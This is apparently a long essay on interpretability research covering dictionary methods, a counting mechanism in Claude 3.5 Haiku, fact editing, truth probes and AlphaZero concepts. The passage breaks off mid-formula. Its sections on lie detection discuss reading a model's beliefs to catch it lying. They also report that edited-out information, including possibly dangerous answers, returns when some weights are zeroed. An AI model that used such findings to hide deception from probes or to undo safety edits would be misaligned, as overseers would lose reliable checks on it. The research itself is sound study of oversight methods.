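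Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary rather than the model. They first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real models, four leading types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth found 43%, in each case mostly the most common ones. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly all the rare directions, which is where Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the dangers to be.

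One study on Gemma 2 2B compared ordinary dictionaries of 73,728 entries with two restricted versions. In the first, the directions stayed at their random starting values, and training could adjust only when each entry became active. In the second, the directions could move, but only a short way from those values. This milder version did almost as well as normal training, accounting for 79% of the variance against 85%, and its descriptions scored 0.88 against 0.90. It did as well or better at edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

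The milder version is less random than it sounds, because its entries still had plenty of room to learn. "Not far" means that each direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to its start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

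The version with completely fixed directions is the fairer test, and its results were mixed. It accounted for only 58% of the variance, and its editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the normally trained dictionary. But both scored 0.70 at finding a single entry that identifies a concept, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story. A dictionary has so many entries that one will probably match any given concept by luck. A good score on that test alone therefore doesn't show that a dictionary learned anything, though the other two tests suggest that the normally trained one did.

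### Why some researchers still use dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues cite negative results that Google DeepMind reported in 2025 among the evidence that sparse autoencoders underperform on practical tasks. Chanin and colleagues found similarly that none of the sparse autoencoders they tried for Gemma 2 2B matched a linear probe at identifying the first letter of a word.

People who still use dictionaries mostly accept these findings and make more modest claims about the method. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of dictionaries themselves, and suggest that a new type should have to beat the weakened versions by a wide margin.

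A better defence of dictionaries is that they serve a different purpose from probes. To train a probe for first letters, someone must already have thought of first letters and labelled the examples. A dictionary needs no labels, so researchers can use it to find out what to look for. It makes sense that probes do better when researchers already know what to look for, as they do in most of the practical tests.

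### How a model knows when a line is full

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best example of a dictionary used in this way. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that continues one must predict where each line ends. The model receives only a list of tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains. Claude 3.5 Haiku nevertheless adapts to any width from 15 to 150 characters by about the third line.

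In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current one has reached 42 with "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model writes it on the same line. To get this right, the model has to count the characters so far, work out the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written.

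Gurnee and colleagues first looked for these quantities using only probes and interventions, without success. They later realised they had trained probes for the wrong quantities, including a mixture of the position in the line and the line's width, which the model represents separately. A dictionary of ten million entries, produced by a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, gave them a better idea of what to look for. One entry was active when the line had between 35 and 55 characters so far, and another when it had between 45 and 65. There were ten such entries, with overlapping ranges that grew wider at higher counts. Place cells in the brains of mice behave similarly, each firing when the animal is in a particular spot.

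Usually two of the ten entries were active at once, one weakening as the next grew stronger. This suggested that the entries marked positions along something continuous. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. The ten entries sat at intervals along the curve, and blending neighbouring entries reproduced it closely, with slight kinks at the entries themselves.

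The model stores the count on a curve that winds through six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts apart without requiring very large activations. If it used a straight line, it would have to put neighbouring counts so close together that noise would blur them, or make the activations for high counts enormous. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

The curve also makes comparison easy. Line widths have a similar curve of their own, and an attention head compares the two by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. On a straight line, this would give the count *i* times the width *w*, which just keeps growing and has no special value near the edge. On a circle, with each character worth a small angle *t*, a head can first rotate the counts forward by five characters. The comparison then gives

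cos(t(i + 5 − w))

which is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate it in this way. They found about three in a set, each with a different offset. One of these heads responds in much the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17, and the others resolve the ambiguity.

Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, and it scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, where guessing would score 0.5.

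### What the interventions showed

A probe could read the count from a single straight line with great accuracy, although the model does not store the count on one. A good fit was therefore not enough evidence that the model stores it on a curve.

Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions from an early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks and hardly worse at predicting anything else. Then, in the sentence about aluminum, they replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts. Doing this in the six dimensions was enough to change the model's decision about whether to break the line.

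The researchers also used their account to predict a mistake. The heads that measure line width normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In files that record code changes, they also attend to the symbol "@@", which marks where it makes sense to restart the count. Putting "@@" into ordinary prose should therefore disrupt the count. When they tried it, the model no longer predicted a line break before "aluminum". Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect. Pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more, and many of the most disruptive came from code. This is stronger evidence than most explanations of language models can offer, because nobody would have guessed the error from the model's normal behaviour.

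### The complexity tax

The ten entries and the curve are both true descriptions of the same activations, but the entries give a person much more to keep in mind. Suppose there were ten entries for width as well. Using entries to explain how a head compares count with width would then take 100 numbers per head, one for how strongly each count interacts with each width. With curves, it is enough to say that the head rotates one of them by a few characters. The dictionary breaks the model into many small pieces, which leaves the researcher with a true but needlessly complicated account. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax."

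A reader who had seen only the list of 100 numbers might well have concluded that the model was too complex to understand. Using a different unit shortened the explanation of the same data and didn't require a larger computer, so this part of the difficulty was conceptual.

Still, Gurnee and colleagues think they would probably never have found the curve without the dictionary. They were at first confused by dozens of entries that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they learned what each one tracked only by running tests on specially prepared text. Automatic descriptions of the entries would probably not have helped much. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats part of the study on open models and reports that such descriptions often miss what the entries do in counting.

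Even with the curve, the way the model computes the count remained the most complicated mechanism in the study. No single head contains the algorithm. Several heads each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct it for unusually long or short words. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97%. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, and their account of how it chose the word "aluminum" relied only on dictionary entries.

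Character counts were a convenient subject, as the researchers acknowledge, because everybody knows what a character count is and it is easy to produce text of any length. To draw a curve for irony or politeness, someone would first have to know what varies along it.

### What counts as a feature

How many features Claude 3.5 Haiku has for its position in a line depends on what counts as a feature. Counting dictionary entries gives ten. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and affect behaviour but deliberately leave its shape open, so by their definition the whole curve representing position can count as one feature. They also warn that a structure that passes this test may be only one of several that represent the same concept. For example, finding a direction that makes a model refuse requests does not show that refusal is represented only in that direction.

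In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition, in which a feature is any subspace, or set of directions, within the activations. Whether a feature means anything to people is a separate question that needs its own evidence. The six dimensions are a feature under this definition, but so are any six dimensions chosen at random. This prevents researchers from treating a subspace as meaningful just because it is called a feature. It also means that an autoencoder yields features by definition, so finding them is not a discovery.

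Both definitions still treat a representation as a collection of things that are each present to some degree. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that a plain collection cannot capture order. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), their sum is (2.6, 1.5) for both "dogs jump" and "jump dogs". Summing would also give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation.

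A dictionary could get round this with separate entries for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would need an entry for every pairing of word and position, or 10,000 entries for 1,000 words and ten grammatical positions. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks instead have one vector for each word and one for each position, 1,010 in all, and a general rule for combining them. For each word in a sentence, the rule multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in its position's vector, which produces a grid. It then adds up the grids and converts the total into a single list of activations.

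To test the proposal, they fitted such an equation to the representations inside various networks, then replaced those representations with the equation's output. The networks' behaviour hardly changed. They also edited a language model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's position to the object's, and the model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation even worked for pairings missing from the data they had fitted it to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. A list of 10,000 unrelated entries could not do that, because it would have no entry for a missing pairing. This is good evidence that the combined entries are not the model's basic units, at least in the tasks they studied.

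### Whether extraction can give a single answer

Squires and Ravikumar study when it is possible to prove that only one set of concepts fits a model's activations. With such a proof, researchers would not need to argue about units. Squires and Ravikumar treat concepts as hidden causes of the activations and ask whether two different sets of causes could produce exactly the same data.

Their simplest example has an activation with two possible values, *u* and *v*, each of which occurs half the time. In one theory, there are two equally common concepts, one that always produces *u* and one that always produces *v*. In another, concept *a* is present three quarters of the time and concept *b* the rest. When present, *a* produces *u* two thirds of the time and *v* otherwise, while *b* always produces *v*. This also gives *u* half the time, since ¾ × ⅔ = ½. But a *v* always indicates the same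 concept in the first theory, whereas in the second it is equally likely to come from *a* or *b*.

More observations of the same kind cannot decide between the two theories, because both predict them perfectly. The problem therefore differs from the complexity of a long proof, which a large enough team could work through. Researchers can instead add an assumption. For example, assuming that each concept always produces the same activation rules out the second theory. Squires and Ravikumar prove a general theorem that determines how much ambiguity remains under a given set of assumptions; in favourable cases, only the labels are arbitrary.

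So extraction can be unique, but this is guaranteed only when the assumptions hold. Chanin and colleagues' autoencoder recovered all the artificial features only when they occurred independently. In language, however, one feature very often implies another, as being a poodle implies being a dog.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that better data can help. One method they describe uses pairs of texts that differ in some of their concepts. There is a proof that it recovers whatever varies between the texts, apart from order and scale. They compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, which requires a magnet because even careful looking or weighing won't distinguish them. The right texts can be just as necessary. If every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method will recover the two as one concept, and separating them requires texts in which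 the sentiment changes but the topic stays the same.

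## Asking where a fact is stored and what a model believes

Researchers can define a technical term they coin, such as "superposition", as they please. But when they ask where a language model stores a fact or whether it believes what it writes, they are using words that already have meanings. We expect a letter stored in a desk to be in one drawer, and the drawer to be empty once the letter is taken out, but both expectations may be wrong for a fact stored in a network.

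### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations.
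2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the recorded activations for one token at one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information that the answer depends on.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the 15th layer at the last token of the subject's name (here, the end of "Needle") recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the multilayer perceptrons and little from attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that perceptrons in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

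To test this, they changed the weights. Part of each perceptron is a grid of weights, *W*, that turns one list of numbers, the key, into another, the value. On their hypothesis the key identifies the subject and the value encodes what the model has learned about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then adjusted *W* so that the Space Needle's key, k*, produces it:

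W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* cancels the fraction and leaves v*, as intended. The method, called rank-one model editing (ROME), calculates the list *u* from k* and a sample of keys in ordinary text, so that the edit changes the values of other keys as little as possible.

In a test on 7,500 false statements, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. After one edit gave Pierre Curie's field as medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood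 where and how the model stores facts.

Their own hypothesis weakened that inference. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit could succeed at a layer where the model had not stored the fact.

### The traced layer and the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J completes correctly. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing finds there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding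 the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of this result is less striking than it seems, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, so little variation among facts was left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, where success varied more. Tracing never accounted for more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. Even when they designed the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with the same noise on the subject's name, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

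Tracing is still useful as a rough guide. Hase and colleagues credit it with pointing to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best on average. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the same general region in models that fill in masked words in varying order instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them.

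The traced layer can also depend on how the prompt is worded, which shouldn't happen if tracing finds a fixed place where the fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording.

### More than one route to an answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs to recall a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation through only selected layers. The skipped layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need Merkel's information in the skipped layers.

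The shortest routes that Hochman and colleagues found averaged about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial encoding of the name. Many routes skipped layers in the middle. For about 80% of the facts, a second search found a different set of layers that also gave the right answer. Hochman and colleagues call the view that particular perceptron layers store facts "simplistic and misleading", though they admit that the model may never use the second route unless someone interferes with the model.

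This makes ROME's success puzzling, because changing one layer ought to leave other routes to the old answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit produces a signal at the edited layer about 35 times as strong as the usual one. Attention in later layers then gives this signal too much weight, and the new answer overrides the old one.

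If the edit had replaced the old fact, removing part of the edit should not bring the fact back. Holmov and colleagues searched for a single set of entries in the edited grid that would undo many different edits when set to zero. In GPT-2 XL, setting 10% of the entries to zero made the original answer more likely than the new one for 82% of facts not used in the search. Across three models and two editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. When they kept the same entries at zero during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

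The old facts had therefore survived most of the edits. This helps explain why an edited model often gives the new answer to a direct question but doesn't apply it to related ones. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) warns that edits may rely on meaningless shortcuts to produce the desired output, and describes failures when the prompt contains a negation.

Other evidence suggests that some knowledge is more localised than these results imply. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons specific to each of 200 well-known people, places and other things, and found candidates in the early layers of seven models. Activating such a neuron on a placeholder word could let the model answer questions about the matching subject, and this worked better than activating the wrong neuron. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models.

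### Is "where is the fact stored?" a bad question?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle describes a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the University is. The visitor assumes the University is another building, but it is the way the places already seen are organised. Ryle calls this a category mistake. One view is that the search for stored facts makes the same mistake, because if a model's answer depends on the way many layers work together, the fact is not a separate thing that one of those layers could contain.

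Hase and colleagues take a milder view, that tracing and editing answer two different questions and both are reasonable. Researchers use tracing to find where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, and editing to find where a change will best alter the answer. An edit can work in many places, so its success in one does not show that the fact is stored there.

The milder verdict fits the evidence better. The question "Does one layer hold this fact?" makes sense even if the answer turns out to be no. The answer could have been yes, and results on neurons in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that something close to yes is sometimes right. It would be a category mistake to learn how all the layers contribute and then keep asking which of them really has the fact.

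It also helps here to distinguish content from vehicle. If the content is that the Space Needle is in Seattle, its vehicles are the parts of the network that carry it. These may include weights, which stay the same between prompts, and activations, which last only while the model processes one. Causal tracing restores activations, whereas ROME changes weights. One content can also have several vehicles, as it would if the model could use both of the routes Hochman and colleagues found. Even the content may be less unified than it looks, because Meng and colleagues needed a separate edit to change the answer when the prompt began with Seattle and asked for its landmark. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) goes further and argues that models store facts partly according to the format of the task.

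So the apparent conflict between tracing and editing was largely conceptual, since separating the two questions resolves it without new data. Listing all the routes to each fact, for every wording and task, is a problem of complexity, which conceptual distinctions will not solve.

### Reading one's own assumptions back

Such questions can also go wrong through what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith called an inscription error, in which people impose assumptions on a system and then read them back out "as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery or theoretical result". *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to mechanistic interpretability.

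Pafla and colleagues take an example from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude. To explain how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the researchers grouped its features by hand under labels such as "capital" and "Texas". Pafla and colleagues object that people supplied these concepts and could then mistake them for the model's own. The risk is real, but researchers can still use a label they supplied to make a prediction that might fail. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which their choice of labels could not have guaranteed.

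Researchers using causal tracing risk an inscription error if they take the layer with the largest effect to be the fact's location. Some layer will always have the largest effect, so the procedure yields a location whether or not the fact has one. Comparing different wordings of the same fact tests the assumption that it has a location, and the assumption failed in *KnowledgeDebugger*'s examples.

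### How to train a probe for truth

Many researchers hope to catch a model lying by comparing what it says with what it believes, which requires a way to read its beliefs. Williams and colleagues describe how philosophers influenced this work. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave a language model statements labelled true or false and trained a probe to predict the labels from the model's activations. The probe did well enough that they called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels. They looked for a property in a model's activations that, like truth, holds for either a statement or its negation but not both.

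The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that such probes may detect something else that happens to match truth in the training data. A small invented example shows how:

| Statement | True? | Do the two names often appear together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

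A probe trained only on the first two statements could get a perfect score by learning either property. If it had learned which names go together, it would get both of the last two wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes generalised badly from plain statements to negated ones.

Adding negations to the training data would rule out the property in the table but not every alternative. The property "most people would accept this" matches truth in all four rows. It also satisfies Burns and colleagues' requirement, since people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. More data of the same kind would not separate this property from truth. Researchers need statements that most people get wrong, and they need new examples for each new alternative.

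Truth is also the wrong target for finding beliefs, because beliefs can be false. If a model has learned the wrong year for a battle from its training data, a perfect belief detector would mark that year as believed. Anyone who used a perfect truth detector to catch lies would see the year marked as false and accuse the model of lying when it was only mistaken.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about representations in general. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches for things on the wrong side, although the image contains as much information as before. We say their vision misrepresents where things are, and the amount of information cannot explain why. The paper therefore separates four questions: whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format makes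 it easy to use, and whether the system uses it. A successful linear probe shows that a state carries information and is some evidence that the format is easy to use, but it does not show that the system uses the information. In the XOR network discussed earlier, one unit encoded the first input but had no effect on the output.

### What would count as a belief?

In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief:

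- **Accuracy.** It should mostly be right about matters the model is in a position to know.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logical relations, so that the model does not represent both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects, from geography to chemistry.
- **Use.** It should affect what the model does, in a way that makes sense given what it represents.

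They say that a representation can meet these conditions to varying degrees, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it a belief. The first condition requires only general accuracy, so it allows false beliefs.

Some evidence supports applying the term "belief" to language models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new sets of statements in response to the criticism about generalisation, then intervened on the representations they found. The interventions changed whether the model treated statements as true, which is relevant to the condition that a model must use a representation for it to count as a belief.

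However, changing a model's behaviour by editing a representation is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested Alpaca-7B on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, then chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Shifting these heads' outputs in the direction associated with true answers made the model more truthful, and doing the same to random heads was much less effective. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

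They then used a training procedure to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads were often as effective as those chosen by probes, and about as effective as retraining across all the heads. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five worked just as well alone, and none of those five had an accurate truth probe. The heads chosen by probes kept only a slight advantage, on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers and not by what it writes.

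Something similar happened with facts. Later layers respond to the whole residual stream, so a well-designed change made at any of many places can affect their output. An edit trained to produce truthful answers shows what a head can be made to do, but the condition of use concerns what the head already does. Removing a representation, or replacing it with one the model produced for a different statement, is a better test of whether that condition is met.

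Another difficulty is that representing a statement as true or false differs from having an attitude towards it. A person can believe that the house is on fire, imagine it, or intend to bring it about. A model writing a crime novel produces many false sentences, and its activations may well mark them as false, but it isn't lying. Williams and colleagues note that on the usual definition a lie also requires an assertion, and that philosophers disagree about whether language models make assertions.

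### Belief as a disposition

Ryle would probably have objected to the whole search. In his view, belief is a pattern in what someone does and would do. Someone who believes that the ice is thin is ready to say so, skate carefully, warn others and draw the obvious conclusions. Looking for a belief among a model's activations would then be a category mistake, like seeing a university's colleges and asking where the university is.

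This is a useful warning against expecting a belief to be a sentence written somewhere inside the model. But dispositions have causes that people can investigate. Glass is brittle because of how its atoms are bonded, and a scientist who studies the bonds is not making a category mistake. Researchers could similarly look for whatever makes a model answer, reason and act in line with a claim across many situations. There might be no single cause, or there might be different causes for different subjects, and in either case the condition of uniformity would fail.

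Ryle's view also gives lie detection a clearer aim. A liar's words on one occasion conflict with what the same person says and does on others. A good detector would therefore use a model's activations in one conversation to predict how the model would behave in others, such as ones where it has no incentive to mislead. Researchers can check these predictions without first deciding whether the model has beliefs.

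A truth probe can also lead to an inscription error, since its training forces it to sort every statement into "true" or "false", and it would sort recipes and poems the same way. If the probe works on unfamiliar subjects and on negations, that is evidence about the model, but the fact that it gives one of two answers is not.

### Borrowed words can improve

Researchers need not avoid everyday words. People described things as hot or cold long before they had a science of heat, and they did not distinguish heat from temperature. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Black observed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while its temperature stays the same. Separating the two made both into useful quantities, although people still confuse them in everyday speech. Researchers may be splitting the question "Where is the fact?" in a similar way, into one question about what carries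 information and another about what controls the answer.

Researchers could instead invent new terms, which would avoid misleading associations but give them less guidance about what to look for. The word "belief" gave them reason to test negations and to ask whether the model uses what it represents. Those tests exposed the weaknesses of the early probes.

A model that has stopped giving dangerous information may still be able to give it. In Holmov and colleagues' experiment, the old answers came back when they set a small share of one layer's weights to zero. Researchers who think of facts as stored objects may overlook this danger and assume that the model has lost the information.

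## Teaching people concepts found in a machine

People use their own concepts, such as "fact" and "belief", to explain language models. If an explanation fails because of the human concepts it uses, researchers can also find a concept in a machine and teach it to people. Chess is a good place to try this because machines have outplayed the best people for decades and it is easy to check whether a player's moves have improved.

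### Looking for concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network rates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to explore many lines of play. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers can accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though it was not trained on human games.

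The overlap may be smaller in the deeper layers, where the network decides on its move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. This fits the idea that the network develops concepts of its own. But the deeper layers could also hold the same information in a different format, as Othello-GPT did with "black" and "white".

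Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the concepts that people lack. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations. To find one, they took a position, the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some lines that it had considered and rated lower. They then searched for a direction on which the preferred line scores higher at every step:

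v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

Here *z⁺* is the list of activations after a move in the preferred line, and *z⁻* is the list at the same depth in a rejected line. Many directions meet this condition, so they favoured those with few non-zero numbers. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

This procedure yields many candidate concepts, some familiar and some useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. The student learned more from these positions than from random ones from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

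To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's activations on its own games, and then from patterns in its activations on grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better fit, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both tests. A concept that passes is rare in grandmasters' play, but grandmasters may still know it.

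### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The players first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

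| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls cannot have a standard error much below 0.32. Even with a standard error of 0.32, the average gain would be more than twice the error.

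A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of players, although Schut and colleagues had compared their student network with one trained on random positions. They acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think players of this standard do so anyway. The order of the puzzles was random, so the later ones may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems fair.

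*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compares people who learned about electrical circuits on their own with people who received either machine-written explanations or short explanations by experts. All participants then took tests in two related subjects. The experts' explanations helped people who had started out stronger. The machine-written ones did not help, although they received higher ratings for quality. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a similar test for machine discoveries in general, which is whether people do better with the machine's teaching than they could without it.

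### One move, with and without a pawn

In one of the chess puzzles, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural move that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This is the same position that the grandmaster's move produced, again with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

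This makes little difference until a few moves later, when a black knight moves aside and exposes White's queen to a bishop. White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. But the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king, so White has the better position, though White would be losing if the pawn were still on its starting square.

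Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation, and each idea in it has an ordinary name, but the concept itself is hard to state. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and, much later, sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans improve White's pieces and exploit a weakness, but that is true of thousands of other plans. They concede that what the examples share is "perhaps not immediately clear". The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so he or she may have learned something that nobody has yet put into words.

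### An argument for new words

Schut and colleagues taught with examples instead of words, but Been Kim, a member of that team, argues in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) that people will need new words for machines' concepts. The paper starts from the idea that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was favourable and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the machine's version its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

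A new word also needs a useful level of detail. "Thing" conveys almost nothing because it applies to everything, while a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs round one table would rarely be used. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim compare a full account of a network's circuits to the word for the chair arrangement, and tests of its behaviour alone to words like "thing". They want words between these extremes that people can also combine with their existing language.

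They answer the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts by arguing that a machine with superhuman abilities is likely to widen the gap. They also doubt that a complete map of a model's features and circuits would be enough to understand it, because biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still do not understand the worm. Jonas and Kording's experience with a processor supports this point.

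Another objection is that existing words are enough, since we can always give a longer description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim grant that this may be possible, but ask us to imagine having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. This concession makes their claim weaker than their title, because it allows that we could understand AI using our existing vocabulary if the descriptions were long enough. Length can matter a lot, as it did for the XOR function with twenty inputs, which is easy to describe with the word "odd". But "odd" helps because people already know how to tell whether a number is odd, and a new label for something in a network does not come with that knowledge.

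### Adding a word to a language model

A language model starts by looking up each token in a table that gives a list of numbers, called its embedding. To teach the model a new word, researchers add one row to this table, usually copied from some neutral word, and keep every other weight fixed. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word, and pair each request with an answer of the kind they want and one of the kind they don't. Training then adjusts only the new row to reduce a loss of this form:

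loss = −log σ(β(g − b)) − log σ(βg)

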